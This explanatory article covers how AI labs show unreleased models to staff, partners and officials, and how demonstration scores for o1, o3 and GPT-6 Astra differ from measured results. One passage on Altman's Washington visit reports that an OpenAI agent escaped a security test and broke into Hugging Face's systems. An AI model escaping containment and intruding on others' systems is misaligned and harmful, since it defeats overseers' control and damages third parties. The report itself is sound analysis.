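# Internal demonstrations of unreleased AI models and the staged disclosure of their capabilities

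## What do labs show of a model before they release it?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually have a new model working weeks or months before the public can use it. Staff see it first, as OpenAI's did at a company meeting in July 2024. Government officials, business partners, investors or hired testers may see it next. The company may also publish test scores, or something the model has produced, while keeping the model itself on its own computers. Some models are never released. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, relays an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said some of their companies' newest systems may never reach the public.

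An internal demonstration shows an unreleased model to a company's own staff, and a private demonstration shows one to chosen outsiders. In both cases, the audience sees what the model can do but does not receive the model.

### Why the model works before the product does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, divides the making of such a model into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting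 base model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use for a particular job.

Post-training makes a model useful. A large part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. The reward can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a calculation is correct or a program passes its tests. Developers also train language models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and models trained this way are called reasoning models. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube" and gave a justification for every line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues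 and chose the coffee bean.

Those steps use computing power every time someone asks a question, so a model's capability depends on more than its weights. The same model can do much better at competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions when its operator lets it compute for longer. A company could therefore demonstrate a model at a setting that it would never offer to ordinary customers.

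During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can run each one as soon as it is saved. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as alternating between training and testing until the model meets the developer's specification, so a company will often have a checkpoint that can do something remarkable before it has one it is willing to sell. A product also needs more than a model such as GPT-5. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other software.

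In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal score. OpenAI's was an experimental model that the company had not released. When a company later sells a descendant of such a model, customers may get a different checkpoint from the one that earned the score.

### From the first showing to open weights

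A model that goes all the way to the public usually passes through these steps, roughly in this order.

| Step | Who sees the model | What they get | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal demonstration | The company's own staff | A presentation or a live trial | There is no access to withdraw, but staff remember and may talk |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their daily work | Use of the model for the company's own tasks | Use can stop; code and research made with its help remain |
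| Private demonstration | Chosen officials, partners or investors | Outputs, often with company staff at the keyboard | There is no access to withdraw, but the impression remains |
| Outside testing | Evaluators from other organisations | Hands-on use for a set purpose | Access can end; the findings remain |
| Preview announcement | Everyone | Public claims, scores and samples, before public use | No |
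| Limited access | Vetted organisations or people | Use of the model, usually on the developer's terms | Access can end; users keep the outputs |
| General release | Any customer | Use of a model that the developer still runs | Access can end, at a commercial cost; users keep the outputs |
| Open weights | Anyone | The parameters themselves | No |

Bengio and colleagues use "deployment" to mean putting a system into operational use, whether inside the company or outside it, and "release" to mean making a model available to others. A model that writes code for its developer's engineers is therefore deployed, even if nobody else ever uses it.

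The line between testing a model and deploying it is blurry, since an engineer may test a checkpoint on Monday and rely on it by Friday. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats this as a legal problem, because rules that regulate "deployment" but exempt "research" can end up exempting an internal system in full operation. The paper also describes internal deployment as affecting everything the public later receives, because companies use their strongest models to speed up work on the next ones. For the same reason, a company cannot fully reverse an internal deployment by switching the model off.

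Seven of the 13 large developers scored in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) publicly disclosed the stages of their model's release, which is one of the index's 100 indicators. According to the index, common stages are internal deployment, work with trusted outside testers, A/B testing (in which different groups of users get different versions), availability in some products or countries, and finally general availability. In Google's fairly detailed account, release begins with internal tests, then moves to trusted outside testers and then to a small share of users. It may then expand by country and language, with additional testing before anyone under 18 gets the product.

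Seven of 13 may well overstate how common this disclosure is across the industry, because ten of the 23 developers that Wan and colleagues approached, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, took no part and received no score. A point on this indicator also doesn't show that a particular model went through particular stages. Google, for example, says only that its approach "may" start with internal testing. Nine developers published a roadmap of coming models or products, more than explained the stages of a release.

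Companies disclosed even less about outside testing. Five of the 13 named the outside parties they contract with to evaluate risk, and only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they give anyone specialised access and roughly how many users have it.

The table's last column depends mostly on who runs the model. In a general release, the developer runs it, and customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The developer can close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. It loses that control with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual misusers, but someone who has already saved a copy can keep running it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

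Even when a model stays on the developer's servers, anyone who can query it can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Users keep the answers they have collected even if the developer later closes their accounts. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models by distillation with as few as 1,000 examples.

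Many models skip steps or take them in a different order. Google never let outsiders use Flamingo, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of a fully closed model. Five of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) had released the weights of their flagship models, and a developer that does this has no technical need to offer limited access first. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, *OpenAI reveals its most advanced GPT-5.6 model* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported that access was tightly restricted and most users would have to wait, so the preview announcement and the limited access overlapped.

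A developer can also offer limited access alongside a general release indefinitely. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' own announcements, describes two versions of one Anthropic model, both released on 9 November. Any customer can use Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some business customers through a security product.

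### Existence, results, scores and access

A developer can announce that a model exists, show what it has produced, publish its test scores, or give people access to it. Companies do these separately or in almost any combination.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed the existence of an internal model, called only "Model 2", without letting the public try it. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), the disclosure appeared in a risk report, a routine safety document. Anthropic also reported there that Model 2 outperformed Claude Mythos 5, which Gizchina calls the company's top public model.

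A model's output can become public before the model does. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, made with the help of a research version of Claude. The communities around Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer, and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, said that they had formally verified the proof. Proofs are unusually well suited to this kind of disclosure because other people can check them without access to the model. Most other outputs, such as business plans, are much harder to judge on their own.

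Scores usually appear in a system card, the developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 developers published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. They attribute this difference to commercial incentives, since good capability scores help to sell a model and risk results may invite lawsuits. Only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the capability tests, and no developer disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Most readers therefore have to trust the scores published before they can use a model, and even after release they may be unable to reproduce them exactly.

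Developers can give customers access to a model without disclosing other information about it. Six developers in the Index, including OpenAI and Google, offered their flagship models to customers but scored zero in the category for information about the model itself, including its size and architecture.

When only the developer uses a model, outsiders can learn about it only from what the developer chooses or is required to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four headings for such reports: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Developers could publish some of this information in a system card and send some privately to regulators, in the periodic reports required under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A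 company may therefore have disclosed a good deal about a model to a regulator while the public knows only the model's name.

Staged disclosure means revealing a model's existence, results and measurements, and giving access to it, in steps and to widening groups. Staged release is narrower and covers only access, which the developer grants in steps by model size, user group or permitted use. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size in 2019, Google's published sequence goes mostly by user group, and Anthropic divides customers between Fable and Mythos by permitted use. According to Gizchina's report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2 without releasing it in any form.

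Bengio and colleagues say the purpose of releasing a model to progressively larger groups is to find malfunctions and vulnerabilities before it is widely available. As a rough test, a stage serves this purpose only if the developer learns something from the first group and could change the model or its release in response. Otherwise, it only delays access for everyone else. OpenAI applies a similar idea, which it calls iterative deployment, to a whole series of models. It releases successive models in small steps so that both the company and society can learn from their use.

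According to Exame, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 to give itself more time to meet its own safety criteria. It still released its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November.

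## Why do labs show unreleased models to staff and selected outsiders?

The fullest public record of these demonstrations concerns o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reporters followed the research behind it for about ten months before its release, while OpenAI reportedly showed versions to its staff and to US national security officials. OpenAI has confirmed parts of this history, and other parts come from reporters' anonymous sources.

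### From Q* to o1

In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room as the company pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". The board fired him the next day, and he returned within a week. Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023), in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The article also cited a source who said that a model from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-Star") could solve certain mathematical problems given vast computing resources. The model performed only at grade-school level, but did well enough to make the researchers very optimistic about its future.

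Tong and colleagues could not see the letter or verify what the model could do. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed only that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had told employees what the media were about to report, and did not comment on whether the reports were accurate. When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to say more. The Decoder's _OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q* project_ treats this as indirect confirmation, since he could have dismissed an invented story. That seems a fair inference about the project's existence, but it doesn't explain why the board fired him. Tong and colleagues' sources described the letter as one grievance among many. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, attributes the firing to the board's distrust of Altman.

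By July 2024, Q* had been renamed Strawberry, according to Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'*. Two people told Reuters that earlier that year they had watched demonstrations of what OpenAI staff said was Q*. The system answered difficult science and math questions that commercial models of the time could not. Reuters did not say whether the two worked for OpenAI. A company spokesperson did not directly address questions about Strawberry.

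Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported that, at a company-wide meeting on 9 July, OpenAI presented a five-level scale of progress towards AI that can outperform humans. A spokesperson confirmed this. The article also reported that executives told staff the company was at the first level and close to the second, but OpenAI has not confirmed that.

| Level | Name | What AI at this level can do |
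|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | Come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an entire organisation |

OpenAI considered the scale a work in progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* warned that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the vague term that the levels were meant to clarify.

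Bloomberg also reported, citing an unnamed person, that OpenAI's leaders used the same meeting to demonstrate a research project involving GPT-4, the company's main model family at the time, and that OpenAI thought the project showed new skills approaching human-like reasoning. The spokesperson said that OpenAI is always testing new capabilities internally, which is common in the industry. Reuters could not determine whether the project was Strawberry. It may well have been, given what OpenAI released two months later, but the company did not confirm it.

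In August, The Information reported that Altman's team had demonstrated Strawberry to American national security officials that summer, citing one person with direct knowledge of the meetings. *OpenAI shows Strawberry to feds* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes at length from The Information's coverage, adds that OpenAI researchers hoped to put a smaller, simplified version of Strawberry into a chatbot as soon as that autumn. The company was using the larger version to generate training data for its next flagship model, code-named Orion. The officials may therefore have seen a different model from the one customers later received, much as OpenAI later previewed one version of its o3 model and released another.

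OpenAI released o1-preview to paying ChatGPT users on 12 September 2024. *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) reported that the model was known inside the company as Strawberry. OpenAI said that this early model could not yet browse the web or accept uploaded files. A week later, at an event held with a wireless carrier, Altman promised that users would see it "get a lot better" in the coming months (Axios, *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, 2024).

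After the release, three of the model's researchers discussed the project on a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman said that, as far as he could tell, the name came from a box of strawberries someone was eating when the team needed a code name. OpenAI's own staff have therefore confirmed that Strawberry became o1, but the earlier link from Q* to Strawberry comes from Reuters. One of the podcast's hosts joked that Strawberry was more relatable than Q-Star, and none of the three researchers objected, but that doesn't confirm the link.

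### What the company gets from showing its staff

Labs show new models to staff partly to find faults. Before releasing o1, the team prepared it for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, and colleagues with more contest experience looked at its answers. Lightman recalled that o1 kept using a strange method on one problem, and the colleagues tried to work out why. He thought the model probably hadn't learned the usual approach and had kept trying until something worked. In the contest, o1 earned half credit on a problem that most humans did badly on, but made very little progress on another that most humans solved. Expert staff can spot this kind of unevenness, which an overall score would hide.

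These people were studying the model's work in detail, though. At a company meeting, the presenters choose the questions, and the rest of the staff have little chance to discover where the model fails. Fault-finding therefore explains internal testing and daily use well, but the July meeting fairly poorly. OpenAI also didn't learn everything it wanted to know from staff testing. Brown said at the launch that the company was releasing a preview partly to learn how people used the model and where it needed to improve.

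Internal results also help a company choose what to build. Lightman had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and his colleagues had built several specialised systems for it. A model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them. When the researchers read its working, they saw it get stuck, identify its mistake and try a different path. Lightman had not expected to see a language model do that, and he and Brown both said it strengthened their belief in the approach.

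A promising prototype can attract staff and computing power. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, OpenAI responded to its 2023 advances by setting up an "Agents" team under the researcher Daniel Selsam, whose work contributed to o1. The model also required many staff and GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. A company can't give the same chips to every project, so a working prototype is a strong argument for reassigning them. OpenAI's leaders also had another reason to invest. Brown said they already believed that something in this direction had to work, and kept investing despite early setbacks.

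There is less evidence about morale. According to the reporting quoted in *OpenAI shows Strawberry to feds*, employees showed their co-workers that Strawberry could solve Connections, a New York Times word puzzle. One commenter on the forum replied that Claude 3.5, which was publicly available, could already do this sometimes, though the demonstration may still have impressed colleagues. Brown says he doubted that OpenAI was really focused on AGI until his first day there, when Altman set out the company's priorities at an all-hands meeting. This suggests that company meetings can influence staff, but Altman convinced him with a speech, and none of these accounts describes anyone joining OpenAI, or staying, because of a demonstration.

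An internal demonstration can also alarm people. The Information reported that Q* worried some of OpenAI's safety researchers. If Tong and colleagues' sources were right about the letter, some staff took their concerns to the board, which had the power to act on them. This kind of early warning inside a company only works if someone outside the project learns what the model can do. Reuters' source said that how Strawberry worked was a closely kept secret even within OpenAI, so most employees would have had little basis for a detailed warning.

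### Partners and investors

OpenAI's reasons for showing GPT-4 to Bill Gates and Microsoft in 2022 are easier to see. Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had been meeting the OpenAI team since 2016. In a March 2023 essay, which SHRM reprinted as *The Age of AI has Begun*, he says he challenged them in mid-2022 to train a model that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American high-school students taking university-level courses. The model had to answer questions that OpenAI had not specifically trained it on. Gates expected this to take two or three years. That September, he watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. It then wrote what he considered outstanding answers to six more questions.

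Gates picked the exam himself, which made the result more persuasive than a demonstration using only OpenAI's own examples. But the company had a few months to prepare for the exam.

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had access to its technology, but some Microsoft experts remained sceptical. One was Jaime Teevan, who advised the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and later became a chief scientist at the company. *Still Hellbent on Domination*, a Wired profile of Microsoft, describes a GPT-4 demonstration she was invited to in late summer 2022, in the building where Nadella works.

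Nadella's own test was to have a system translate the Persian poet Rumi. He told Wired that he had noticed new abilities in earlier models, but that trying the model now called GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 fully convinced him. Asia Business Daily's *All In on Translation Reporting*, which relays the interview, reports that Altman had visited Microsoft's headquarters several times to win Nadella over, and that Microsoft had made three large investments by 2023. The first came in 2019, so the GPT-4 showing can't explain the whole partnership, but Nadella's account suggests that it strengthened his commitment.

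OpenAI made similar efforts before o1. Four people told Reuters in 2024 that the company had been privately telling developers and other outsiders that it would soon release technology with much better reasoning. The spokesperson who described the five levels to Bloomberg said OpenAI planned to share them with investors too. When o1-preview came out, the company was trying to raise billions of dollars. Companies routinely tell investors about future products, and doing so helps pay for expensive research. Telling investors makes the model safer only if the company spends some of the money on safety or the investors ask hard questions about risk.

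### Officials

In April 2026, OpenAI held an event in Washington to demonstrate GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, to about 50 people who defend federal computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that most of them oversaw day-to-day security tasks. OpenAI had begun offering the model to vetted users the week before.

Attendees could act on what they learned at the event, because government agencies could apply for access through the same vetting process as commercial customers. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told the audience that the company hoped to work with departments on their most important uses and to build channels for sharing information about threats. OpenAI was also trying to sign up state governments and members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia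 and New Zealand. A defender who learned about the tool at the event could use it to look for weaknesses in an agency's systems, and OpenAI could gain a government user.

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff that month. The topics included what the new models meant for the security of critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had also briefed several other congressional committees and the White House. Axios does not say whether anyone demonstrated a model to the staff.

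Anthropic's briefing came closest to an early warning. The company was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. Anthropic had given access to only about 40 organisations, at least two of them in the federal government. Congressional staff can ask which agencies are prepared and whether smaller utilities need help. This is useful only if they hear about the danger early enough, because many government agencies run old systems that are difficult to patch.

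The purpose of the 2024 Strawberry demonstration is harder to work out. McKay, in *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials*, connects it with an agreement OpenAI announced that August to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to OpenAI's next major model for safety testing. McKay thinks such cooperation is meant to make companies more transparent, deal with concerns early and "stave off unnecessary regulation". Early access for testing is much more useful to a government than a demonstration, because its own experts can choose the questions and look for failures.

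### Are these showings marketing or lobbying?

Critics made the accusation of marketing most directly about the launch of o1-preview. GZERO Media (2024) quotes a commentator, Sevilla, who thought the timing had more to do with OpenAI's attempt to raise its valuation, reportedly to about $150 billion, than anything else. GZERO also objected to words like "thinking" and "reasoning", calling their use a common marketing technique for making products sound capable of human intelligence.

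OpenAI's researchers gave a different reason for the preview. Brown said the team wanted to learn from users, but also to show where the technology was heading, which mattered more than the particular model they were releasing. Staff had debated beforehand whether people would be disappointed that o1 wasn't better at everything. Brown's explanation is credible, since o1 was the first model of a new kind. But investors also care where a technology is heading, so the company could also have had a financial reason to make the same announcement.

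The strongest case for calling a demonstration lobbying involves Astra, an OpenAI model family designed for long-running tasks. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June Altman was urging Congress to reject a system of government approvals for new models and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department. In late July he went to Washington and said on the record that he was meeting senators about upcoming models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, and Altman said he discussed this with the senators "a little bit".

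The evidence that he demonstrated Astra on this trip is weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* cites a report by The Information that he showed it to politicians and regulators that week, which was based on three unnamed people. The timing was convenient. According to Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*, federal agencies were days away from a deadline for a framework to evaluate advanced models, and Altman had reportedly already seen the proposal. So within two months, he asked lawmakers for a particular policy and, if the anonymous accounts are right, showed some politicians an impressive product that the policy would affect.

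However, an impressive demonstration is risky for a company that wants lighter rules, because it can frighten people. In April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee attended a different briefing, on models whose safeguards users had bypassed. They saw how such models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary" and said that the models needed guardrails.

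Critics say large AI companies may want some rules. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports the criticism that certain regulations backed by OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. If so, a demonstration that persuades officials that advanced AI is dangerous could help a company that can afford to comply.

Altman has replied to such suspicion mostly by pointing to OpenAI's cooperation. He said the company let the government review Astra before release even though the process was voluntary, and that working with safety institutes will become more important as models improve. He also said he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework for advanced AI after he testified in 2023. Anthropic described its April briefing as part of its regular contact with congressional staff about capabilities and national security. These replies are evidence that the companies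 share information with government, but they don't rule out a commercial motive or address whether the rules would hurt smaller competitors.

Demonstrations meant to find faults or give early warning serve safety most directly, while those meant to court investors or raise morale mainly serve the company. Demonstrations that help a company decide what to build could serve either purpose, depending on the decision. Government briefings usually serve both to some extent. Companies' public statements offer only limited help in telling the two purposes apart, because a company would describe a briefing as responsible engagement whether it wanted to warn officials or win them over.

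A demonstration's purpose is easier to judge by what the audience could do afterwards. The federal staff who saw GPT-5.4-Cyber could apply to use it on their own systems, so their event had a defensive purpose even if OpenAI also wanted customers. A government tester with early access could find a failure and report it in time for the developer to fix it. An official who only watched a presentation would learn that the model was impressive, and perhaps worrying, but would have to rely on the company for nearly everything else. The single anonymous account of the Strawberry meetings is not enough to establish which position the officials were in.

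## What can a demonstration prove about a model?

A demonstration shows that a model can solve a problem at least once, under conditions the developer chose. That can be important, especially if no earlier model could solve it. But the demonstration doesn't show how often the model would solve similar problems, what each success costs, or whether customers will ever get the same model.

A proper measurement proves more about a model than a demonstration does because the tester sets the conditions in advance. The tester picks the tasks before seeing any results, counts every attempt, records how much computing power the model uses, and marks the answers against a fixed standard. In a demonstration, the company can choose tasks that suit the model, show the best of several runs, let the model run for hours, mark the answers itself, and use a checkpoint that it never releases. This needn't be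 dishonest, since presenters with limited time will usually pick an example that works.

Many demonstrations fall in between. For example, Bill Gates chose the biology exam that GPT-4 took, and he saw the result for the whole exam, not just the model's best answers.

### Why one success can mislead

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that it fails 20 in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. A company that ran this model 20 times and showed only the best run could usually show a success, even though the model fails 90% of the time.

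| Success rate per try | At least one success in 1 try | In 20 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Someone who sees one success and doesn't know that it came from 100 tries can't tell whether the model succeeds 10% or 50% of the time, because either model would almost certainly succeed at least once. The same arithmetic applies if the company tries 20 different problems and shows the one that the model solved. It applies less well to 20 tries at one problem, since a model may make the same mistake every time.

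A low success rate matters less when someone can check the answers easily. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model that succeeds 10% of the time 20 times and keep a program that passes. A doctor who asks a model to read a scan usually can't do this, because nobody knows which of the 20 readings is right.

### The o3 that OpenAI previewed and the o3 it sold

OpenAI announced o3, its successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, about four months before customers could use it. OpenAI relied on its own tests and on one by ARC Prize, a nonprofit, which ran the model on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The main test used 100 tasks that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so the model couldn't simply have memorised the answers.

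At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 at two settings. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing power, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%. ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough but disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped.

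The cost of running o3 was high and uncertain. The model had no public price at the time, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the prices of other OpenAI models. ARC Prize earlier listed the cheaper setting at $200 per task, but its revised estimate is $26 for that setting and $4,560 for the more expensive one. A human would solve one of these puzzles for about $5.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences from the preview that OpenAI had confirmed. The released o3 was a different model, had less computing power for each question, could take images as input, and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the benchmark.

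ARC Prize also tried the high setting, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks. Someone could have reported this as 82%, or as 30% by counting every missing answer as wrong. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing. It also found that the model was more often right on the tasks it finished first, so 82% probably overstated the model's ability. ARC Prize later listed the released o3 at 60.8% on the high setting, for $0.50 a task. That was about 15 points below the preview's score on its cheaper setting, but at a small fraction of the cost.

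The mathematics claim is harder to assess. OpenAI said in December that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, when most rival models scored around 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, measured the released o3 at about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that both the model and the set of problems may have changed between the two tests, so the scores don't show how much of the difference is due to either.

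OpenAI had given some warning. Dataconomy (2025) reports that its research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed the score of over 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. A careful reader could have found both details, but most people heard only about the higher score.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the institute needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known. People should have known about the funding when they judged how independent the test was, although it doesn't show that OpenAI inflated the score.

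The December preview was good evidence that OpenAI's method could reach these scores with enough computing power, but a poor guide to the product customers would get in April.

### Who marked the Olympiad proofs?

The International Mathematical Olympiad makes some kinds of selection much harder. Its organisers write six new problems each year, so a company can't choose the questions or train a model on the answers. In July 2025, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models each solved five of the six problems, worth seven marks apiece, and scored 35 out of 42.

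The threshold for gold that year was also 35, so either result would have been silver if a marker had taken off a single point. The contest's own coordinators, who mark the students' work, marked Google DeepMind's proofs and certified the score. OpenAI recruited three former Olympiad medallists, who marked each proof independently and then agreed on the result.

OpenAI's markers were well qualified, and the company published the proofs, so other mathematicians would probably have found any serious error quickly. A dispute over a single mark would be harder to settle, because markers hired by a company may be stricter or more lenient than the coordinators, who apply the same marking scheme to every contestant. Google DeepMind's gold is therefore the better-supported claim, even though both models seem to have solved the same number of problems.

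The organisers of the International Math Olympiad had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July to share their results, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025). OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, so the public heard about the unofficially marked result first.

In an interview with Scientific American, two OpenAI researchers described the model's failure to answer problem six as progress against hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up plausible answers. Giving no answer is better than giving a false proof, but this was only one problem. It would take many more unsolvable or very hard problems to show that the model reliably gives no answer when it can't find a correct one.

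### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Even an independent tester with a fixed set of tasks can get very different results from the same model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize gave it two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules and goals players have to discover by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

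A model plays a game through software called a harness, which sends it each new screen and passes its moves back to the game. The harness also determines what the model remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets every company's model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise a long game instead of cutting off its beginning.

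ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra did better and cost slightly less to run with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort without those features.

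OpenAI had already argued that the standard setup hid what its models could do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explained that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn and gradually lost the evidence it needed. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

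OpenAI says that it trains and sells its models with these features, so a test without them doesn't reflect real use. ARC Prize replies that a minimal, shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future system with general human-level ability should be able to use it. Both arguments are reasonable. The 99.9% score is more useful to a customer who will use OpenAI's software, while the 62.7% score is a better starting point for comparing Astra with another company's model.

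Scores from different harnesses aren't directly comparable. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a huge increase over Sol. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia, so a near-perfect result doesn't by itself put Astra far ahead of its rivals.

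OpenAI changed some of its other launch figures after publication. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had altered five measurements. Astra's rate of made-up answers, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel was more forgiving. He said the checkpoint, harness and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain any figure they revise. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

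ARC Prize did not claim that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. TNW reports that Astra scored no higher at launch than its predecessor on a broader index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### What outsiders can check without the model

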